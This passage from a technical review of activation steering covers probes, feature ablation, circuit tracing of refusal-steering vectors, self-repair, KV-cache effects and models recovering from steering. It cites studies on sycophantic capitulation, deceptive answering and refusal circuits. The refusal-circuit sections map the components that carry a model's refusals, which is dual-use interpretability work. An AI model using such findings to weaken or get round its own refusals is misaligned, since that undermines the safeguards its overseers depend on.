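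The exact best direction for steering is much less certain. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27–56% better than the mean difference in the first runs. The probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the review's first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

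Sadeghi and Becker also list limits on the main result. They had fewer examples than coordinates, so $\Sigma_W$ had no inverse and the probe end of the family is not the true Fisher discriminant. They calculated all directions from the formula instead of training probes. They computed and tested the truthfulness directions on different questions from the same dataset, and they measured shifts in probability rather than changed answers. The side-effect budget covers only the next word of neutral sentences, so two directions with equal budgets could still disrupt the task by different amounts.

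The mean difference is not always the better steering vector. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. Here too, the direction that best separated the cases was not the best one to add. Adding the mean difference, which separated them best, raised the paper's behavioural score only from 0.13 to 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 0.53.

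### Removing what a probe reads

If a model uses the information a probe reads, removing that information should change the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this feature by feature in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then decomposed the hidden state at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder and ranked its 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and once by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

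Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists ("shared" features) flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. The same number of "probe-only" features, high on the probe's list but not on the other, flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a breakdown in its output. A second set of runs compared more ways of choosing 16 features:

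| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing most to the probe's score on these texts | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so in this model the direction is both readable and causal. Removing the features in the first row, which also come from the probe, flipped nearly as many. Ranking features by alignment alone failed, but that method ignores whether a feature is active on the texts in question. The shared features also had an advantage, because one of the two rankings already estimates influence on the answer. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

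Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked whether a better probe score predicts a larger causal effect. They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to the answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each model they computed a difference-in-means direction between cases where it switched to a wrong answer and cases where it kept the right one, comparing only responses to the same question. Then they scored the direction on questions left out of the calculation. In three models, they also removed the direction at every layer and asked new questions:

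| Model | AUROC | Answers flipped before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The strongest direction reduced flips by about a quarter, while the two weaker ones had no detectable effect. The direction in the 1.5B model had also passed a significance test against shuffled labels, so a study that relied on significance alone could have reported it as a discovery.

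Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three results from three different models can't establish that. The interval for the 1.5B model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The result for Llama is firmer, since its interval excludes a drop that large. They postponed a planned test of a fourth direction, in Qwen2.5 14B with an AUROC of 0.720, to save money. They removed directions but never added one, so they don't know whether adding the 7B direction would make the model give in more often.

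### The logit lens and feature activations

The logit lens has no trained parameters, so unlike a probe it cannot memorise labels. But it leaves out anything later layers do to a vector, such as the processing by the attention head that made the refusal vector readable.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation when added to its hidden states. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering often worked even though the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer. In only 3 of 72 cases did the logit lens find the correct answer when steering failed. Failing to find the answer with the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that a vector has no effect.

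Like a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature that activates on formal letters shows only a correlation with formality. The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows that the features most aligned with a good probe may have little effect on the output. A gradient is closer to an intervention because it predicts the effect of a very small change. But removing a feature is a large change, which may be why removing the features with the highest gradients flipped so few answers.

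### What readouts add to a steering experiment

Steering shows the effect of raising $h \cdot v$, but not whether $h \cdot v$ varies with formality in ordinary use. A readout can measure this on thousands of unsteered replies. If $h \cdot v$ is the same before formal and informal replies, it can't be what makes them differ, so no intervention is needed to reject the natural-use claim for those prompts. If it differs, the measurements also give the range of values the model normally produces, which the researcher needs to choose a realistic steering strength or a reference value for removal.

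Readouts also take little compute. After running the model once over a set of texts, a researcher can store the hidden states and use them to train probes for many properties and layers, whereas each new steering vector or strength requires running the model again. And because readouts don't change the model's activations, they can't produce states the model would never reach by itself.

Probes may also transfer between models better than steering vectors do. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of their three models. A probe transferred through these maps kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean-difference steering vector kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the transferred probe in 11 of 12 cases. This advantage is tentative because the two percentages measure different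 things and some of the loss may come from the maps.

### Why failed steering does not show that information is unused

When a probe finds a property and steering along its direction does nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the model ignores the property. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show several other ways this can happen. They measure the effect of steering by the total probability of words that express the concept. Let $r$ be 1 for those words and 0 for all others, and let $vJ$ be the first-order change in the logits. For a small push, the change in that probability per unit of strength is

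$$\sigma_p(vJ)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, vJ)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The effect is small if any one of the three factors is small.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these changed with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. When Shafran and Geva trained probes only within the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. The original probes had steered badly partly because of the direction training happened to pick.

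The middle factor, responsiveness, depends only on the total probability $P$ of the concept's words, since $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{P(1-P)}$. This is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.0001, so the same push has one-fiftieth of the effect. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words that were already among the top 2.5%. A formality vector may therefore have no effect in the middle of a computer program, where hardly any likely next word is formal or informal.

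The correlation, which Shafran and Geva call alignment, can be negative, in which case the vector suppresses its own concept. The average effect of adding to a component $h_1$ can also be zero even though the model uses $h_1$ in every prompt. For example, suppose later layers compute the product $h_1 h_2$, where $h_2$ is 1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half. Adding $\alpha$ to $h_1$ then raises the product by $\alpha$ in the first half and lowers it by $\alpha$ in the second.

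Information can also be so mixed with other information that no simple edit isolates it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a type of medical error that probes could detect but a fixed steering vector did not correct. The paper estimates that the vector shared 88% of its signal with computation needed for the task. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was evidently using some of the erased information.

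Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a similar case in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which can both interpret and generate images. They computed separate directions from the models' interpretation and generation pathways and removed them while the models solved text-only problems. Removing the generation direction harmed spatial reasoning more than symbolic logic. Probes could also read spatial information from the interpretation pathway, but removing the directions and subspaces they tested there did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing the main interpretation direction damaged performance broadly, so it remains unclear whether the models use the spatial information it contains.

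A null result is more informative when its interval is narrow and the same setup can detect a known effect. Even then, it applies only to the direction, layer and strength tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Aamir and Bin Adil can rule out a drop of 4.8 points from removing their direction, but the model may also represent the user's objection along other directions.

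## Tracing the effect through attention heads and feed-forward blocks

The pathway claim is that specific components carry the effect of steering. To test it, a researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the steering vector and copies a component's output from one run into the other.

The steered and unsteered runs are comparable only while their input text is the same, and steering soon changes the text the model generates. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing, in which they run the model on a fixed text instead of its own output and record its prediction at every position.

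Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of steering on refusal. Their main vector was the mean hidden state on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, and they added it at a single middle layer, at every position in the text. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B complied with at least 99% of harmless requests without the vector and 0–3% with it.

### Scoring every connection

The method treats the model as a graph. An edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change what a head sends to one later block while leaving what it sends to the others alone. For each request, the procedure is:

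1. Let the steered model write a response, always taking the most probable token.
2. Run the model over that fixed response with and without the vector, and save the components' outputs.
3. At each position, find the steered run's top token $y$ and the unsteered run's top token $y^*$. Skip the position if they are the same.
4. Measure the steering effect there as $m = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y^*)$.
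5. Estimate how much each edge moves $m$ from its unsteered towards its steered value.

For example, the steered model may begin "I cannot" where the unsteered model would say "Sure". After "I cannot", both runs may predict "help", so that position gives no information about steering. Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with the unsteered response as the fixed text and averaged the scores.

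Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, and Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 edges after the injection. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from gradients. If $u$ is the output at the start of an edge and $x$ is the input at its end, the estimate is

$$(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), estimating effects from gradients takes a small constant number of forward and backward passes, instead of one forward pass per edge. The main weakness, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, is that an important component gets a low score wherever the gradient is close to zero. Suppose steering raises a neuron's input from 0 to 2, and $m$ rises with a slope of 1 only after the input passes 1. The true effect is 1, but the estimated effect is 0 because the gradient at the unsteered input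 is 0.

Cheng and colleagues used a variant called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steering strengths:

$$(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}\right|_{h + \frac{i - 0.5}{10}\alpha v}$$

In the example, the ten inputs are 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. Five of them are above 1, so the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the right answer, 1.

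Averaging also divides, somewhat arbitrarily, an effect that needs two routes at once. In the earlier formality example, changing the head alone added 2 of the 6 points, and another 3 appeared only when the head and the rest of the stream changed together. If both change in proportion to the steering strength, integrated gradients split those 3 points equally and attribute 3.5 points to the head, or 58% of the total. This is a reasonable compromise, but no single experiment on the head would produce the 3.5-point figure.

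### From scores to a circuit

To build a circuit, Cheng and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges and discarded any that did not lie on a complete path from the steering layer to the output, adding further edges until the circuit reached the chosen size. They then steered the model with every edge outside the circuit $C$ held at its unsteered value, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

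$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the whole steered model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with no steered edges. If the logit difference is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, faithfulness is $8.5/10 = 0.85$, which was their threshold for calling a circuit faithful.

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges needed | Share |
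|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges left out of the circuit recovered almost none of the effect, whatever the circuit's size. Random circuits with twice as many edges recovered less than 10% in Gemma and Llama. The ranking therefore finds edges that carry the effect. Random circuits are a weak baseline, though, because they are likely to miss some of the few strongest edges. Cheng and colleagues also found and tested the circuits on prompts from the same test sets, so the results don't show how well a circuit works on new kinds of request. A circuit of 13,500 edges is also much too large to be an explanation that a person could follow.

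They also found circuits for two other kinds of refusal vector, which they trained by gradient descent instead of computing from means. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10–0.42. But for any two circuits, the larger contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's edges, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another. Some overlap was expected because all the vectors start at the same layer and produce the same sort of refusal, so the gradients in the scores should be similar. The fact that one vector's circuit recovers most of another's effect is stronger evidence that the vectors produce refusal by much the same route.

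The scores can also show which coordinates of a vector matter. Cheng and colleagues set coordinates of the mean-difference vector to zero when their average gradient fell below a threshold. In Llama, they could remove 96% of the coordinates and the model still complied with only 3.5% of harmless requests. When they removed the same number at random, it complied with 96.5%. When they removed the coordinates with the smallest values, it complied with 66%, so a coordinate's size is a poorer guide to its effect than its gradient.

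### Freezing attention weights, values and feed-forward inputs

Edges into queries and keys, which determine which positions a head attends to, make up 69–81% of all edges in the three models but only 0–8% of the strongest edges (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen). Half or slightly more of the strongest edges lead into feed-forward blocks, and most of the rest lead into values or directly to the output.

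These scores are estimates, so Cheng and colleagues also generated complete responses with parts of the model frozen. At each step, they ran the model without the vector on the text so far and stored all its attention weights. They then ran it with the vector, using the stored weights in every head, and took the most probable token. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they left the vector in the residual stream but subtracted it from the input to every value projection or every feed-forward block. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the steered models complied with. A higher figure means the intervention removed more of the steering effect.

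| Intervention during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention weights frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Values frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Vector subtracted from value inputs | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Vector subtracted from feed-forward inputs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Refusal steering hardly needs to change where the heads attend. This result is specific to these vectors, since adding a vector directly to a head's queries can redirect its attention, as *DISCO* (2025) shows. The test also doesn't rule out a role for attention after the first few words, because the unsteered run is given the text the steered model has already written, and by then its attention weights are those for continuing a refusal.

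The routes that matter differ between models. Freezing the values removed almost all of the effect in Llama but only about half of it in Gemma and Qwen. The paper emphasises the value route, and in Gemma and Llama, subtracting the vector from the value inputs weakened the effect more than subtracting it from the feed-forward inputs. In Qwen, the feed-forward subtraction weakened it far more.

The scoring could exaggerate the importance of a blocked route. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a set phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. If blocking a route made the model write nonsense, that would also count as compliance.

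### Why the losses do not sum to 100%

The increases in compliance from freezing the attention weights, freezing the values and subtracting the vector from the feed-forward inputs add up to 89 percentage points in Gemma, 112 in Qwen and 157 in Llama. These increases are not shares of a single total effect.

The tests overlap because freezing the values blocks both the vector's direct effect on them and any change passed on by an earlier feed-forward block. For example, the vector might activate a neuron in layer 17, and a head in layer 20 might copy that neuron's output to a later position. Both tests count this effect, since it stops if the vector is subtracted from the feed-forward input or if the head's values are frozen. None of the tests removes the vector's direct path to the logits through the skip connection.

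Refusing is also an all-or-nothing outcome. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal exceeds a threshold of 6, and two routes supply 5 each. Blocking either route ends every refusal, so each seems to carry 100% of the effect. If the threshold were 4, blocking either route would change nothing, and each would seem to carry 0%. The percentages therefore depend on how far the chosen steering strength takes the model past the threshold. Testing several strengths would show how much the percentages vary.

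### Steering before the last block

Sinii and colleagues traced one of their maths vectors in detail. They chose the one at the second-to-last layer, where only one block remains to process it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14% to 37%.

Moving the vector to after the attention step in that last block, so that only the feed-forward block could process it, kept more than half of the gain. Adding it after the whole block left only its effect on the logits. Accuracy then fell to about the level reached with a vector trained for the last layer, which works mainly by changing the first word of the answer.

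Adding the vector to the input of one query, key or value projection at a time isolated what attention contributed. Adding it to the query or key inputs made little difference in any head, but adding it to the value input of a single head accounted for the gap between skipping attention and steering normally. Because the vector's contribution through the values hardly depends on which positions a head attends to, this head does little more than add a second fixed vector before the feed-forward block.

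The effect was harder to localize in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector raised accuracy from 12% to 20%, and about 70% of this gain remained when the vector skipped attention. No single projection or whole head accounted for the rest, so several heads probably contribute together.

Sinii and colleagues then trained new vectors to be inserted directly after the attention step. These reached 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama, about the same as the originals or slightly better. The result shows that a vector can achieve the gain without attention. Sinii and colleagues also take it as a sign that the original vectors do not act through attention, but it doesn't establish this, because training finds whatever vector works best at a given point. The original Llama vector also lost about 30% of its gain when it skipped attention.

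### How the route depends on the layer

A circuit found for one injection layer may not apply to another. As described earlier, the shift caused by a vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B turns away from its original direction and varies more from token to token as it passes through the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts were least uniform across tokens in the middle layers. One layer after injection, the shift from the first layer's vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with its mean over all tokens. This fell to 0.24 at layer 11 and rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

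Vectors from different layers nevertheless have similar effects at the output. In the Qwen model, the average output shifts they caused had a similarity of at least 0.75 with one another for every injection layer except the last, whose vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the rest. Some similarity is expected, since training rewarded all the vectors for the same answers. But even without the last layer, the shifts formed two clusters, one for layers 0–17 and one for layers 18–26, and the vectors inside the network pointed in very different directions. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence that the vectors act through the same pathway. To establish that, a researcher would have to repeat the patching at each layer, which neither study did.

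### Choosing heads from unsteered runs

Patching can also guide where to steer. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that contribute to a behaviour in the unsteered model, then added vectors to those heads. They paired contrasting prompts, such as requests for verse and for prose, with the long responses that each produced. They patched each head's activations between runs on the contrasting prompts to measure how far that head shifted the model from one response towards the other. They also tried attribution patching, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and a version that knocks out heads instead of patching them.

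They tested three behaviours (refusing, being less sycophantic and writing in verse) in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. These are average success rates over many steering strengths and numbers of heads:

| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
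| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Attention-head knockouts | 26% |

The averages are low because they include many poor settings. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal in one model.

The choice of heads mattered most for verse. With difference-in-means vectors in OLMo 2 13B, the success rate averaged 34% for heads chosen by activation patching, 12% for heads chosen by probes and 11% for random heads. Sycophancy was so easy to reduce that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time on the original dataset. For some models and behaviours, steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering a few.

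Sankaranarayanan and colleagues show that heads that carry a behaviour in ordinary runs tend to be good places to steer it. They do not trace what happens after the injection, so these heads may not be the ones that transmit a vector added to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues patched steered runs, which gives more direct evidence about which heads transmit it.

### Self-repair

Surprisingly, knocking out heads identified useful ones no better than chance. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, so removing an important head seems to do little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when a whole attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained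 the compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

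Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the scaling factor rises by 2%, the new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. On the tokens where a head contributed most, this rescaling offset roughly 30% of its direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide.

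Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Self-repair can hide components from tests that remove one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, eight known backup heads help to complete sentences with the right name when the three main heads for the task are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked every head except the main three by the damage from removing it alone, which separated the backups from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much more each one mattered once the main three were gone raised the AUROC to 0.94.

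*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) challenged the idea that such heads respond to damage. On the same name task, the seven heads that fitted its account all oppose the main heads even in the intact model. Weakening the main heads would then weaken this opposition, which looks like repair. On this view, the apparent repair also depends on how far an ablation moves a component. Setting an output to zero changes it by a different amount than setting it to its average, and either change can fall outside the model's normal range.

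For steering, the main risk is that freezing one route understates its importance. When Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights, the values and feed-forward blocks could still adjust, so the small losses of 3 to 11 percentage points may understate what attention normally contributes. Their faithfulness test is less exposed to this problem because it holds every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value, so those edges cannot compensate.

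Rushing and Nanda also point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide the most important ones. It is more likely to hide components of borderline importance. They advise against setting outputs to zero and suggest freezing the normalisation factor during ablation. A pathway test can also freeze suspected backup components together as a further check.

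### How far one behaviour and a few models generalise

Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer in each of three models with at most 8 billion parameters. Refusal may be unusually easy to trace. It tends to begin with one of a few set phrases, and a model that has written "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, so steering the first few tokens can decide the whole response. Cheng and colleagues also say that they did not look closely at the feed-forward blocks, although these receive about half of the strongest edges.

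The maths vectors are a useful second case because a correct solution depends on many more tokens than a refusal does. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, too, changes to queries and keys contributed little to the effect. But that test covered only the last block, so the middle layers, where people usually steer, remain untested for maths.

There is fairly good evidence that a steering vector can work without redirecting attention. The evidence on which other components carry its effect is much weaker, because the answer varied even between models steered to refuse. Attention weights might matter more for a behaviour that depends on reading one part of the prompt instead of another, such as following the system prompt when the user contradicts it. Neither refusing harmless requests nor solving a maths problem tests this.

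## How steering one token affects the tokens that follow

Patching compares two runs over the same fixed text, so it can't trace what happens after steering changes a word. In ordinary use the model writes hundreds of words, most of them after the first change. The vector can affect a later token in three ways. First, the hook adds $\alpha v$ to each new token's hidden state. Second, the model attends to cached keys and values that it computed from earlier steered states. Third, the words the model chose under steering become part of its input, just as words typed by a user would.

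Steering one token can affect later tokens through the text alone. Suppose a formality vector only changes the first word of a letter from "Hi" to "Dear". Even an unsteered model will probably continue formally after "Dear", so the whole letter sounds formal although the vector changed only one word. Scoring the finished letter can't distinguish this vector from one that makes every sentence more formal.

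### Separating steered states from steered text

Four runs can separate the two. The researcher lets the model answer the same email with and without the vector and saves both replies. Teacher forcing then runs the model over each reply twice, once with the vector and once without. Because the two replies differ, the researcher appends the same request to both, such as "Now write a subject line", and records the log-odds of a formal opening against a casual one. The results might be:

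| | Unsteered reply in context | Steered reply in context |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered states | −2 | 1 |
| Steered states | −1 | 3 |

The top-left cell is the baseline. The top-right cell gives the effect of the steered words alone (+3), since no hidden state in that run contains the vector. The bottom-left cell gives the effect of the vector when it can't change any words (+1). The bottom-right cell is ordinary steering, with a total effect of 5. The two separate effects add up to 4, so the remaining point appears only when steered states and steered words occur together. The states contribute 1 point when the unsteered reply is in context and 2 when the steered reply is, the same ambiguity that arose when freezing an attention head.

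The effect in the bottom row could still come from repeatedly adding the steering vector or from the cached keys and values. To separate the two, the researcher repeats the run with the hook switched off from the appended request onwards. Any remaining state effect must have come through the cache.

A weakness specific to the top-right cell is that the model is given a reply it would be unlikely to have written, presented as its own earlier words. The model may respond to this mismatch as well as to the formality of the words.

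Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used a design very close to this one. They made a vector from the difference between passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. The model then wrote short descriptions of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. They steered the model during the turns about one zone, switched steering off, and asked it to choose a zone. They measured the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name.

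More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Part of this effect remained when Berg and Kaiser reprocessed the same transcript without steering, so the words alone influenced the choice. The original cache had a further effect, although the visible tokens were identical. They then repeated the test with descriptions written without steering, adding the vector only while the model built its cache. The cache had much the same effect as before. This effect was robust in five of seven models, grew with steering strength, and was close to zero on average for random directions.

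Because steering was off when the model chose, repeated addition of the steering vector can't explain these results. The effect was about as large when the same passages described another person's visit, so the stored states seem to represent whether the zone is good or bad rather than how the model itself fared there.

### How much the cache carries

A single steered position can in principle act like an extra word in the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves this for one attention head with all other states fixed. Suppose the head reads the last prompt token with unnormalised attention weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$, and an added prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. Changing the last token's state reproduces the head's output exactly if its new weight and value are

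$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

If the original token has an attention weight of 2 and the added token has a weight of 1, for example, the steered token must have a weight of 3 and a value that is two-thirds its original value and one-third the added token's. This requires some direction that changes the token's attention score without changing its value. The match is exact only for certain queries, and the possible error grows as queries get further from them, so one fixed vector will generally not reproduce a prompt's effect perfectly for a whole response.

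Across four models and five tasks, *One Token Can Be Enough* found that steering a short span from the last prompt token onwards, sometimes just that one token, often gave much of the control that steering throughout does. Such brief steering even affected the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. But steering a token changes both the cache and the words that follow, and these experiments do not show which change causes the later effects.

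*VERS*, which steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, directly measured how much of the steering effect passes through the cache in 789 answers with 1.93 million tokens. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after a steered break, the vector changed the token's probability by a median factor of 793. The vector could reach the other tokens only through the cache, and it changed their probabilities very little. The lasting influence on those answers must therefore come mostly from the words chosen at the breaks and from steering again at the next break.

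This is compatible with Berg and Kaiser's result. They steered every token of six turns and then asked about what those turns described, whereas *VERS* edited a few scattered positions and averaged over ordinary reasoning text, where the edited positions are irrelevant to most tokens. How much of the steering effect the cache carries depends on how many positions are steered and whether later tokens attend to them.

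When the researcher steers every token, the effects can compound, because each newly steered token also attends to keys and values from earlier steered ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary steering unstable. It instead edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt.

### A gain in accuracy that comes mostly from one word

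The clearest example of steering that affects later tokens only through the generated text is the maths vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at that layer acts only on the logits, so none of its effect comes through the cache. The vector closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training.

The vector aligned best with the token "To" under the logit lens. Across 1,000 problems, it raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, almost entirely at the first position of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

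This experiment approximates the top-right cell of the design, but only the first word comes from the steered text, and the unsteered model writes the rest. Most of the benefit of the vector, which was trained on maths rewards, comes from opening the answer in a way that this model already handles well. Without this test, one might have concluded that the vector holds some general reasoning skill.

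The 75% is an approximate share, because the prompt always supplies "To", while the vector only makes it more likely. The remaining gain could come from other changed words or from the vector's push on later logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the favoured first word was "Step", adding that word to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always picked the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because its effect isn't limited to the first position and also disturbs later steps.

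The more effective vector at the second-to-last layer promotes "To" as well, so some of its gain may have the same source. But at later positions it also promotes words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin code comments.

### Recovery while steering continues

A model can return to the topic after steering has pushed its text off course, even while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple explanations, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound answer, though with a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

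They used sparse-autoencoder features as steering vectors and set the strength of each so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of responses and recovered in 3.8%. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in under 1%. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate in the large model, 3.6%, so recovery doesn't depend on using sparse autoencoders. Five models are too few to tell whether the difference between them reflects size, architecture or training. The judge also missed any recovery that wasn't explicit in the response.

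The models never restarted an answer in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering caused the restarts. This control doesn't show how, because the unsteered answers averaged 90.9 out of 100 and the models had little to correct. A steered model might have reacted to the vector in its hidden states or only to the off-topic words it had written.

#### The restart

To test the effect of the words alone, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses, placed them at the start of a new answer, and let the model continue without steering:

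| Condition | Started again | Corrections that improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Same source prompts, steering throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |

Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not be detecting the vector itself. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the openings came from responses that the steered model had eventually corrected and may be easier to recognise as mistakes than typical steered text. The selection also favoured prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, which helps explain why the steered rate is below the overall 7.4%.

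#### Staying on topic afterwards

After the restart, the vector still pushes every token towards the wrong topic. The corrected text might be enough to keep the model on track, since it now has relevant words to continue from. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries, using a separate relevance score:

| Text scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered response with no added opening | 8.7 |
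| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening, matched in length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction, under steering | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest may occur because an explicit admission of a mistake keeps the model on topic better than ordinary relevant text does, or because the correction triggers some internal process that counteracts the vector.

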